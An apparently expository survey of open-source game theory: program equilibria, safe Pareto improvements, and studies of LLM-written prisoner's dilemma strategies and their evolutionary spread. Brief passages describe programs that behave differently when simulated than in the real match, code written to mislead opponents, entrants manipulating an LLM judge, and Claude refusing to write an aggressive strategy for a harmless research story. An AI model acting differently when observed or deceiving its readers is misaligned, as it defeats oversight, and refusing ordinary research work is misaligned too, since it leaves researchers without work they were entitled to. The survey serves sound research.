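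Reading a program also takes effort, and *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that commitment can lose its value when observing the leader slightly lowers the follower's payoff, just as it can when the observation is noisy. In many standard games, the equilibrium payoffs are then the same as if the follower couldn't observe the leader at all. A follower who already knows what the leader will do has no reason to accept a lower payoff to check, so the commitment goes unobserved and has no effect. Commitment regains its value in models where players are less than fully rational. An opponent who needs a programmer or several model calls to understand a program faces this kind of cost, but none of these studies measured its effect on submitted programs.

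### Agreeing on a safer game

When everyone can see the instructions, players can reach better outcomes than a race to commit would produce. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) studied games in which each player sends a delegate under a contract that the other side can observe. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes their result as a partial folk theorem. Under a folk theorem, players can reach any feasible payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each gets at least what they could guarantee alone. In chicken, a driver can guarantee 1 by swerving, so payoffs of 3 each qualify, as do many other divisions. The theorem doesn't determine which division the players will settle on, and each principal may reject an offer of 3 in the hope of getting 4.

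In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for agreements that don't require the principals to settle this disagreement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if that holds no matter how the representatives would have played.

In one example, two countries both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a representative, who decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so by default both arm, and if both also demand the desert, there is a war. The countries could instead agree that neither representative may raise an army, and that both must treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war, although it would be harmless without armies.

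| Who demands the desert | True payoffs, both armed | True payoffs, neither armed | Payoffs the representatives must pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3 and −3 | 1 and 1 | −3 and −3 |
| Only the first | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Only the second | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Neither | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The representatives now face the same numbers as before, so Oesterheld and Conitzer expect them to make the same choices. Where there would have been a war, both countries now get 1 instead of −3. Otherwise, they get what they would have got anyway. The pretended −3 is essential because, with the true payoffs, demanding would always be the better choice in the unarmed game, and both countries would end up with 1. A country that had expected to win the desert and get 2 would then refuse the agreement.

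The argument rests on the assumptions that representatives never choose an option that another option always beats, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption seems doubtful for language models. In the 2025 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about scientists hiding findings from a colleague. Willis and colleagues solved this by setting a similar situation in commercial engineering. If the story can affect whether a model writes a strategy at all, it may also affect which strategy the model writes.

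It is also hard to prove that a representative pursues the agreed payoffs. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) point out that this would require a high degree of insight into how the representative decides. They propose token games instead. The players first promise what they will do after each combination of token moves, then write down their moves, which mean nothing in themselves. Anyone can then check whether the players kept their promise.

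*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies this to a version of chicken in which a collision gives each driver −9. If both write "dare", a random draw makes them collide with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, so each gets −2 on average instead of −9. In the other cases they coordinate on a move that gives the first driver 8 and the second 0, then share the gain through payments. Every payoff in the token game is half the original plus 2.5, so the drivers have the same reasons for their choices as before, and neither is worse off in any case.

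Such an improvement doesn't always exist. In the simpler chicken game above, every outcome except the collision is already efficient, meaning that neither driver can gain without the other losing. A theorem in the 2026 paper implies that no token game can safely improve on this one unless money changes hands. The paper's experiments measure how often improvements exist in randomly generated games, but don't test whether anyone would play as the theory assumes.

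*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes a procedure for submitted programs called renegotiation. Each side starts from a default program. If the two defaults would produce a bad result for both, such as a collision, the submitted programs switch to an outcome that both principals prefer. This works only if both sides submit programs that renegotiate, so it belongs with the programs in the next section, which read each other's code.

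### The operator

Every arrangement in this section needs an operator to collect and run the programs. The operator's most immediate problem is safety, because a stranger's code could delete files, read the other entries or change the scores. Willis and colleagues could check every program by hand in 2025, but their 2026 study had 9,216 programs, which made this impractical. At that scale, an operator would normally run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to other files or the internet.

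The opponent also has to trust that the program on display is the one that plays. If an opponent swerves because of an "always straight" program, but the principal secretly submitted one that swerves, the opponent earns 3 instead of the 4 it would have earned by going straight. The opponent would at least detect this cheating, because a single swerve proves that a different program played. A program that goes straight half the time is harder to check, because either move is consistent with it. For promises that involve chance, Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest using public random numbers or a cryptographic coin toss, so that anyone can verify the draw afterwards.

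Programs that stay secret until the end of the match need a different safeguard. The operator can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each program at the deadline, a short string that changes if anyone alters the code. After the match the principals reveal their code, and anyone can check it against the fingerprint and rerun it on the recorded moves. This exposes a substitution only after it has affected the match, so it deters cheating only if the cheat would lose reputation or face a penalty.

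The operator also sees every program before play and could pass one to a rival or quietly alter its moves. The organisers in Bonn did alter moves, but to stop two students from colluding. Even an honest operator can't guarantee that readers will understand the programs it shows them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner instructed some of their models to mislead opponents through the presentation or logic of their code, and such code would be just as misleading if the operator displayed it in full.

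## Programs that cooperate by reading each other's code

In an open-source game, even a single round of the prisoner's dilemma can end in cooperation. A program that reads its opponent's code can cooperate with programs that would cooperate back and defect against the rest, so a principal who submits a program that defects may lose the opponent's cooperation. It is hard to write a program that can tell which opponents would cooperate back, because an opponent's choice may depend on running the same test on that program.

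### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest test compares the two texts. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates if the opponent's source is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In Python it could look like this:

```python
def copies_only(my_source, their_source):
    if their_source == my_source:
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

The operator can supply the program's own text, or the author can write a quine, a program that reproduces its own source.

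If both principals submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each principal gets 3. If one principal submits anything else, the texts differ and the other program defects. A principal can get at most 1 against a defector, so neither gains by deviating, and the pair is a program equilibrium. The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces it to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

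Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium as well, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, the kind of result described in the previous section, for games with any number of players. A player's threat point is the highest payoff the player can get when all the others choose their strategies to minimize that payoff. Under the theorem, program equilibria can produce exactly the payoffs that give every player at least their threat point and that the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, at random if necessary.

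The proof again uses identical programs. Each contains every player's agreed strategy and, for each player, the punishment strategies the others would use to hold that player to the threat point. The program compares its text with all the others. If they all match, it plays its agreed strategy. If one differs, it plays its part in punishing that player. A player who submits a different program gets no more than the threat point, and so gains nothing by deviating.

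In the prisoner's dilemma the threat point is 1, which allows some lopsided agreements. Suppose one program always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. The first principal gets 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 on average and the second gets 3 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.4 = 3.8. Both get more than 1, so this is an equilibrium too. The first principal would have no reason to deviate even if the other program cooperated only a third of the time.

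The theorem covers a restricted programming language without loops, in which every program finishes. Its larger practical weakness is that the principals must submit the same text. If one adds a space at the end of a line, both programs defect and each principal gets 1 instead of 3, although each program would have cooperated with a copy of itself. In an interview with Filan (2026) for *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld gave another example. One author writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two rules mean the same thing, but the programs defect against each other.

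Principals who can talk beforehand can agree on the program text they will submit. A program could also carry a list of acceptable opponents, but Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2014) object that the programmer would then have to work out in advance which ones to include.

### Simulating the opponent

A reworded copy behaves like the original, so a better test would be based on behaviour. A program could run the opponent's code to see how it would play against the program, then copy that move. It would cooperate with a program that always cooperates and defect against one that always defects. But if both principals submit such a simulator, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end.

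Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by adding a small probability, ε, of cooperating without looking:

```python
import random
EPSILON = 0.1

def grounded(opponent):
    if random.random() < EPSILON:
        return "C"
    return opponent(grounded)
```

Here `opponent` is the rival's program, ready to run. Suppose two such programs meet, and the first three runs each start another simulation, but the fourth cooperates without simulating. The third run then copies the fourth, the second copies the third, and the first copies the second, so the program cooperates. The same happens wherever the chain stops, so two of these programs always cooperate with each other, even if their authors formatted them differently or chose different values of ε.

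If both programs use the same ε, the average length of the chain, *N*, satisfies *N* = 1 + (1 − ε)*N*, because the first run always happens and, with probability 1 − ε, starts another chain of the same average length. This gives *N* = 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, a program needs ten runs on average, counting its own and nine simulations. The opponent also needs ten on average to make its own choice.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent, with the chain of simulations taking the place of earlier rounds. He showed that the same construction works for other two-player games and for any repeated-game strategy that reacts only to the opponent's last move, and that the resulting program is as exploitable as the original strategy. Against constant defection, for example, the program above scores 0 to the opponent's 5 with probability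 ε, and otherwise both score 1, so it trails by 5ε points on average, or half a point when ε = 0.1.

### How large ε can be

A larger ε makes the program faster but makes defecting against it more attractive. To find how large ε can be, consider a rival that cooperates with probability *p*, independently in each run. A single *p* describes any rival that receives the same input in a simulation as in the real match and cannot otherwise tell them apart. A rival that could tell the two apart, perhaps by checking a clock, could cooperate in the simulation, defect in the match, and earn 5 almost every time.

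Oesterheld's program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies a simulated move, so it cooperates with probability *q* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the rival earns on average

3*pq* + 5(1 − *p*)*q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

Substituting for *q* gives

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)*p* − (1 − ε)*p*².

A rival that always cooperates (*p* = 1) earns 3. One that always defects (*p* = 0) earns 1 + 4ε, which is no more than 3 as long as ε is at most 1/2. Keeping ε within that limit doesn't ensure that always cooperating is the rival's best choice. When ε is 1/2, a rival that cooperates half the time earns 3.125, more than it would by always cooperating or always defecting. It gains because its simulated move and its real move are drawn separately, so it sometimes cooperates in the simulation and defects in the actual game.

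The slope of the formula at *p* = 1 is 1 − 3ε. Because the curve bends downwards, full cooperation is the best reply only if this slope isn't negative, so the correct upper limit on ε is 1/3.

The same limit applies to a rival that defects only rarely. If it defects in the real match, it gains 2 points, getting 5 instead of 3. If it defects in the simulation, the program copies the defection in the real match, and the rival loses 3 points, getting 0 instead of 3. The simulation takes place only with probability 1 − ε, so the expected loss is 3(1 − ε). Rare defection doesn't benefit the rival if this loss is at least 2, which again gives ε ≤ 1/3. In the repeated game of the first section, two tit for tat programs were in equilibrium if the probability of another round was at least 2/3. The probability of a simulation, 1 − ε, has to meet the same condition.

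The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld's 2022 note uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, for which ε can be as high as 2/3. Defection then gains 1 point whatever the opponent does, so the *p*² term disappears and checking only constant defection gives the correct limit. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the fastest safe program has ε = 1/3 and needs three runs on average, but it scores 1.67 points less than a constant defector it plays against. Lowering ε to 0.01 cuts the gap to 0.05 points but raises the average to 100 runs.

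### Proving what the opponent will do

A program can also reason about the opponent's code without running it. Barasz and colleagues describe FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers, in which statements about programs can be encoded as statements about numbers.

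Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though they seem to face the same regress as two simulators, since each needs a proof about a program that is itself looking for a proof. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic which states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Here, P is the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

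1. If there were a proof of P, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so P would be true.
2. The formal system can establish step 1 from the code alone, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P.
4. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

As long as the axioms prove only true statements, an opponent can't exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only after proving that the opponent will too. A player who deviates by defecting therefore gets a payoff of at most 1. The argument depends on what the programs do, not on how their code looks, so it also works for FairBots written in different programming languages.

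FairBot as described may search for a proof forever, so it isn't quite a program. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied versions that only check proofs up to a chosen length in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. Their "defect unless proof of cooperation" is FairBot with such a limit, and two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members in their audiences, around 95% wrongly predicted that the search would reach its limit without finding a proof and the program would defect.

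Two copies of the opposite program, "cooperate unless proof of defection", defect against each other if the limit is high enough, even though each gives the other the benefit of the doubt. The program never exploits anyone, since it defects only after proving that its opponent will defect. But Löb's theorem also applies when P is the statement that both programs defect. If a proof of P existed, both programs would find it and defect, so P is provable and both defect. As Oesterheld told Filan, "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the logic, so these programs produce whichever outcome they look for a proof of.

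The kinder program also fails if its limit is too low. If it searches only proofs of up to ten characters, it can't find a proof that an always-defecting opponent will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. The outcome of a match between the kinder program and the strict one was still an open problem in 2022. Critch and colleagues conjectured that the strict program would defect and the kinder one would cooperate, but couldn't prove it.

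The search can also be slow. If a program tries all possible proofs in alphabetical order, the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that two programs that try the known proof of cooperation first would finish almost at once, but this shortcut helps only with opponents that the programmer expected. They conjectured that two of these programs could use existing proof software to reach cooperation on an ordinary computer, but left this as an open problem.

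### Mixing the approaches, and exploiting the naive

Two principals who both want cooperation might choose different methods, but Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that simulators and provers still cooperate with each other. When FairBot meets a simulator with a positive ε, FairBot can prove from the simulator's code that it will cooperate if FairBot does. A proof that the simulator cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, which would make the simulator cooperate, so Löb's theorem applies as before. The exact-copy program defects against all the others, and they defect against it, except that the simulator still cooperates with probability ε.

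FairBot and the simulator also cooperate with a program that always cooperates, although they could earn 5 instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious flaw and propose PrudentBot. It cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against a program that always cooperates, because the second condition is false.

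| Program | Against a reworded copy | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Simulator with ε | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects, except with probability ε |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with simulators, because a simulator sometimes cooperates even with a constant defector. In Oesterheld's note, the modified PrudentBot accepts a proof that the opponent would defect against a constant defector with at least some chosen probability. If that probability is higher than 1 − ε, PrudentBot defects against the simulator.

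Oesterheld is less sure that defecting against an unconditional cooperator is wise. In the interview, he described a principal who chooses at random from a list of programs. The first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that exploits the first therefore loses the second's cooperation. Filan worried that most things a program meets weren't designed with any strategy in mind, so cooperating with all of them would be wasteful. In a tournament, whether to defect depends on how likely an unconditional cooperator is to be a naive entry. Nobody in either discussion measured this, but the crude programs people have entered in real tournaments suggest that naive entries aren't rare.

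### Three or more players

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains that Oesterheld's simulator works poorly in larger groups. With three players, each run simulates the other two players' programs with probability 1 − ε, so it starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average, or 1.8 when ε = 0.1. At that rate, the tenth generation alone would have about 357 runs on average, and the process might never end.

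Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, requires fewer runs but loses information. In one example, players 2 and 3 each decide whether to give all three players 3 points each or take 8 points for themselves. Player 1 can do nothing or move 3 points between players 2 and 3, in either direction. If players 2 and 3 both give and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6 points.

Player 2 can raise its score from 6 to 11 by taking. If player 1 responds by moving 3 points away from player 2, player 2 still has 8. Player 2 drops below 6, to 5, only if player 3 starts taking as well. Both others must respond to deter player 2, so player 3's taking can be either an offence or a punishment. If player 1 simulates just one opponent and sees it take, player 1 can't tell who took first.

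Cooper and colleagues solve this with a sequence of random numbers that all the programs can read. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. This count, *T*, acts like the number of earlier rounds in a repeated game. If *T* is zero, the program makes an opening move without simulating any program. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs, including itself, at each earlier round, giving them the sequence with some numbers removed from the start. The simulated programs get smaller counts, so the process must stop. The results give the program a complete history of play, including which program defected first.

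Cooper and colleagues recover almost all of Tennenholtz's theorem when the programs share random numbers. Their programs can then sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than the threat point. Without shared random numbers, a version of the method still works when each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects of each player's action, as in the example. But no simulation-based method can reach every payoff covered by the theorem without shared randomness, and researchers don't yet know exactly which payoffs such methods can reach.

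The method could be very slow. If it is implemented literally with three players, a program with count *T* causes 4 to the power *T* runs in total, because every simulated program runs simulations of its own. A count of 9, the average when ε = 0.1, means about 262,000 runs. An operator could avoid most of this work by storing and reusing results, but the programs would then depend on the operator for more than a fair match.

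### Programs in practice

People who enter open-source tournaments have mostly used much cruder methods. Filan took part in one run through the prediction market Manifold, in which entrants wrote short JavaScript programs and the organisers disqualified any that ran too long. Many programs searched the opponent's code for text that signalled cooperation. As Oesterheld remembered it, programs in an earlier tournament, around 2014, looked for particular words, and the winner contained those words but defected anyway. Filan realised afterwards that he should have entered helper programs that cooperated only with one chosen program, then bet on that program to win, much as the Southampton team had sacrificed most of its entries for a few.

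In the Open Strategy Dictator Game, an online tournament, entrants describe their strategies in a few paragraphs of ordinary language instead of writing programs. In each round, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, reads two players' descriptions and decides how one player would divide a sum with the other. When a reader suggested using programs that could examine or run each other, the organiser replied that this had proved unworkable, because it is too hard to write a program that can analyse another program complex enough to do the same.

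This objection is strong against programs that try to understand arbitrary code. No general method can determine what every possible program will do, and a proof about a complicated opponent may be too hard to find even when one exists. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* calls proving the behaviour of an arbitrary program very challenging and describes simulation as more intuitive.

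The objection applies much less to simulation, because Oesterheld's program runs its opponent instead of analysing it. The program is a few lines long and can handle an opponent of any complexity, including a neural network that nobody knows how to prove things about. But the opponent has to finish running. If it takes a second, the simulator takes at least as long, and if it never stops, both programs can be disqualified. Simulation is therefore workable between two programs with a generous time limit, which is a more modest result than a reader might infer from the theorems.

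Moving to ordinary language also has drawbacks. The model decides every division afresh, so the same description could lead to different decisions, and the tournament is closer to direct play with published instructions than to a match between submitted programs. Entrants also have an incentive to write text that manipulates the model instead of describing a strategy. Another reader predicted this manipulation, and the organiser responded that he reviews the entries by hand and rejects clear attempts. A program that searches for a keyword is just as easy to fool, but a simulator is harder to fool with wording because it considers only what the opponent does.

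A language model might also help with the analysis that the organiser found too difficult for programs. However, the models that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested were significantly less accurate at predicting programs that use chance. Oesterheld's simulator uses chance, so a principal who relies on a model to read the opponent's code may misjudge one of the programs that cooperate most reliably.

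## Prisoner's dilemma strategies written to a chosen disposition

When programs can't read each other's code, they can still secure cooperation by retaliating in later rounds, as tit for tat does. The 2025 study by Willis and colleagues, described in the first section, examined whether GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write programs that do this when asked for an aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategy. The researchers then simulated which disposition would spread if principals copied whoever earned more.

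### Three ways of asking

Each model wrote 25 strategies per disposition with each of three prompt styles. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* (Willis, Du and Leibo, 2025), a short version of the study limited to GPT-4o, describes the styles. The Default prompt explains the game and asks for a strategy with the chosen disposition. The Refine prompt begins the same way, then has the model list criticisms of its strategy and rewrite it. The Prose prompt replaces the game with one of four stories that have the same incentives, such as a diplomatic negotiation over trade protocols. The model writes a strategy for the story and then converts it to the prisoner's dilemma.

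Claude's refusals to write aggressive strategies occurred with one of these stories, which Willis and colleagues then replaced. Their results therefore don't measure how often a principal would have received no program.

GPT-4o turned every strategy into Python. For each model and prompt style, the 75 programs then played one another in matches of 1,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated the tournament 20 times. In a noisy version, each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite.

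### Aggressive programs win matches but earn less

Under the Default prompt without noise, cooperative and neutral programs cooperated with one another in at least 98% of their moves, whichever model wrote them. Aggressive programs usually opened by defecting. GPT-4o's aggressive programs cooperated in 28% of their moves against neutral programs, which cooperated in 42% of theirs. Claude's aggressive programs cooperated in 15% of their moves against cooperative programs, which cooperated in 16% of theirs, so they gained almost nothing from their aggression. Some of Claude's aggressive programs tried cooperating after a long run of mutual defection, so they cooperated slightly more with each other (21%) than with any other programs.

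The table gives average points per round without noise. Neutral programs scored much like cooperative ones.

| Model and prompt style | Aggressive against aggressive | Aggressive against cooperative | Cooperative against aggressive | Cooperative against cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Default | 1.81 | 2.09 | 1.55 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4o, Refine | 2.20 | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.99 |
| GPT-4o, Prose | 1.65 | 2.29 | 2.08 | 2.82 |
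| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.41 | 2.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Refine | 1.87 | 2.18 | 2.10 | 2.86 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Prose | 1.64 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.64 |

In every row, an aggressive program outscores its cooperative opponent but earns less than a cooperative program would have in its place. A principal who expects a cooperative opponent should therefore ask for a cooperative program.

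Whether an aggressive or a cooperative program earns more against an aggressive opponent depends on the prompt style. With the Default prompt, an aggressive program by GPT-4o earns 1.81 and a cooperative one 1.55, so it is a Nash equilibrium for both principals to ask for aggression, even though each would earn 3.00 if both asked for cooperation. Willis and colleagues warn that aggression could sustain itself in this way. The payoffs for Claude's Default programs have the same structure. With the other two styles, a cooperative program earns more even against an aggressive one, so a principal has no reason to ask for aggression.

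Refinement helped GPT-4o's aggressive programs mainly by making them cooperate more. Willis and colleagues consider this potentially dangerous, because it narrows the gap between aggressive and cooperative programs and so makes aggression more viable. But it also makes aggression much less harmful, since a cooperative program earns 2.53 against a refined aggressive program and only 1.55 against an unrefined one.

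### What a 10% error rate does

Noise hurt Claude's programs more than GPT-4o's. Under the Default prompt, the average score between two cooperative programs fell from 3.00 to 2.62 for GPT-4o and from 2.99 to 2.07 for Claude.

If both players always try to cooperate, both moves go through as intended 81% of the time, and each player averages 2.89. Two tit for tat programs do worse because each copies the other's accidental defections. In the long run, all four combinations of moves become equally common, and each program averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. Claude's cooperative programs scored below 2.25, which suggests that they retaliated more harshly than tit for tat or were slower to forgive.

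Willis and colleagues estimate from the scores that about half of the rounds between these programs ended in mutual defection, which is slightly too high. Even when both programs intend the same move, errors make their moves differ 18% of the time, so at a score of 2.07, at most about 42% of rounds can have ended in mutual defection.

The Prose style helped Claude here, and cooperative pairs averaged 2.51. Willis and colleagues suggest that a realistic story helped the model allow for accidents. However, Claude's three dispositions became nearly indistinguishable in this condition, so a principal who asked for aggression would have got much the same behaviour as one who asked for cooperation.

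### Against human-written strategies

Willis and colleagues also entered the programs in a tournament with 11 well-known human-written strategies, including tit for tat and one that chooses at random. Each disposition competed as a single player that drew one of its 25 programs at random before every match. Over 200 repetitions with the Default prompt, the cooperative and neutral players did well and the aggressive ones did badly.

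The opponents explain part of this. Against tit for tat, constant defection averages 1.004 points over 1,000 rounds, and no program can average noticeably more than 3. Against a random player, constant defection averages 3 and constant cooperation only 1.5. An aggressive program's rank therefore depends on how many of its opponents retaliate, and it would have been higher in a field with more naive entries.

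The programs also contributed to the poor results, because GPT-4o's refined aggressive programs did markedly better against the same 11 opponents. But the refined programs also cooperated more, so it is hard to call this a gain in aggressive skill. The model may have interpreted "aggressive" more mildly after criticising its first attempt.

### Copying success with the Moran process

To find out which dispositions would spread, Willis and colleagues used the Moran process, a standard model of selection in a small population. In each step, every player plays a match against every other. The process then picks one player to copy, with probability proportional to its total payoff, and one player to replace, uniformly at random. This repeats until every player has the same disposition.

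Suppose three players, one of each disposition, use Claude's Default programs. If each match yields its average score, the aggressive player earns 1.42 + 1.44 = 2.86 points per round from its two matches, the cooperative player 4.39 and the neutral player 4.45. The process therefore has a 2.86/11.70, or about 24%, chance of copying the aggressive player, compared with about 38% for each of the others. If it copies the neutral player and replaces the aggressive one, the next population has two neutral players and one cooperative player. No later player can then be aggressive, because the process only copies dispositions that are still in the population.

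Luck matters in such small populations. If all dispositions earned the same, each would take over with a probability equal to its initial share. If aggressive players always earned *r* times as much as everyone else, *i* of them would take over a population of 12 with probability

(1 − *r*^(−*i*)) / (1 − *r*^(−12)).

With a 10% disadvantage (*r* = 0.9), four aggressive players have a 21% chance of taking over instead of 33%, and eight have a 52% chance instead of 67%. With a 30% disadvantage, the chances fall to 4% and 23%. Real payoffs change with the mix of players, so the formula is only a guide.

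The simulations had 12 players, and each player again drew a random program of its disposition for every match. Selection therefore acts on the disposition principals ask for. A particularly good aggressive program can't spread on its own, because copying it passes on only the request for aggression.

### How often aggression took over

The table gives the percentage of 100 runs that ended with only aggressive players. The even start had four players of each disposition, and the aggressive start had eight aggressive players and two of each of the other dispositions.

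| Model and prompt style | Even start | Even start, noise | Aggressive start | Aggressive start, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Default | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| GPT-4o, Refine | 19 | 28 | 49 | 63 |
| GPT-4o, Prose | 13 | 23 | 35 | 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Refine | 16 | 37 | 50 | 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Prose | 14 | 17 | 41 | 61 |

Aggression always did worse than the 33% expected by chance from an even start without noise, and usually worse than the 67% expected from the aggressive start. The exception was GPT-4o with the Default prompt, where aggression is the best response to aggression, and 66% of runs ended with only aggressive players. Aggression is also the best response to aggression among Claude's Default programs, but the aggressive programs earn so little against the others that a cooperative minority could usually overcome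 them. With 100 runs, the standard error is up to 5 percentage points, so smaller differences in the table mean little.

Noise increased aggressive endings in eleven of the twelve comparisons, even though it made aggression a worse choice than neutrality against every type of opponent, for both models and all prompt styles. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression, since an opponent can't tell a deliberate defection from an accident and may hesitate to retaliate.

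A simpler reason is that noise makes the payoffs more equal. Every pairing of Claude's refined programs averages between 1.95 and 2.24 points under noise. The dispositions score so similarly that the outcome is close to random, and the results of 37% and 60% are within sampling error of 33% and 67%. In these experiments, noise reduced the penalty for aggression but didn't give aggression a clear advantage.

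### Repeating the study with newer models

Both models date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) applied the same tournament and Moran process to four newer models, with 500 runs per condition. The figures are again the percentages of runs that ended aggressive.

| Model and prompt style | Even start | Even start, noise | Aggressive start | Aggressive start, noise |
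|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Default | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Refine | 23 | 29 | 59 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Prose | 5 | 28 | 32 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Default | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Refine | 21 | 36 | 56 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prose | 24 | 40 | 65 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Default | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Refine | 27 | 32 | 62 | 66 |
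| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Prose | 19 | 36 | 60 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Default | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Refine | 4 | 25 | 28 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Prose | 12 | 31 | 46 | 66 |

The main result is that, from an even start without noise, aggressive programs took over less often than chance would predict for all six models. Zúñiga Bolívar instead reports that cooperation was the most common outcome in ten of twelve cases. That count is less informative because neutral and cooperative programs behave so similarly that luck largely decides which of the two takes over. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the Default prompt was not among the ten only because neutral programs won four more of the 500 runs than cooperative programs did.

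Models whose runs end similarly can also write different programs. With the Default prompt and an even start, 2% of runs ended aggressive for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive programs cooperated with each other in 21% of moves, more than with any other programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive programs never cooperated with each other, but did so in about 30% of moves against cooperative programs. These rates contradict Zúñiga Bolívar's description of the two models' aggressive programs as closely alike.

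The effects of the prompt styles also changed. The Prose style removed the incentive to answer aggression with aggression for GPT-4o, but had the opposite effect for both Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive programs earned 1.29 points per round against each other, while its cooperative programs earned 0.99 against the aggressive ones. With noise and an aggressive start, 77% of that model's runs ended aggressive, compared with the 67% expected by chance, so noise and aggression together did produce an advantage here.

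Refinement made aggressive endings more common for all four newer models when aggressive players started in the majority and there was no noise. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of aggressive endings rose from 12% to 59%. But two of its aggressive programs averaged 1.00 point per round before refinement and 2.43 after, so the percentage alone exaggerates the harm.

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the provider is the best predictor of how a population ends up. The data support this only loosely, since Google's two models differ considerably from each other, and which looks more aggressive depends on the prompt style. Each model also coded its own strategies, so differences in programming skill could affect the results, and a comparison with the 2025 study changes both the programmer and the strategist. The additional runs reduce only the effect of chance in the simulation, because they all use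 the same set of 25 programs per disposition. Another set from the same model might behave differently.

Other work provides some support for differences between providers. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that Payne and Alloui-Cros found Gemini models aggressive and OpenAI models cooperative in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), where the models chose each move directly. *Not a Monolith* (2026) extended the Moran experiments to models from four Chinese labs and reports differences between the labs.

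### From tournament programs to deployed agents

Willis and colleagues suggest that the models' cooperative tendency may come from training them to follow human values. It may also come from their training text, which probably covers this game and its most famous strategy, tit for tat. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, show that models readily reproduce known strategies. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 without naming the game, and called the moves L and R. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round.

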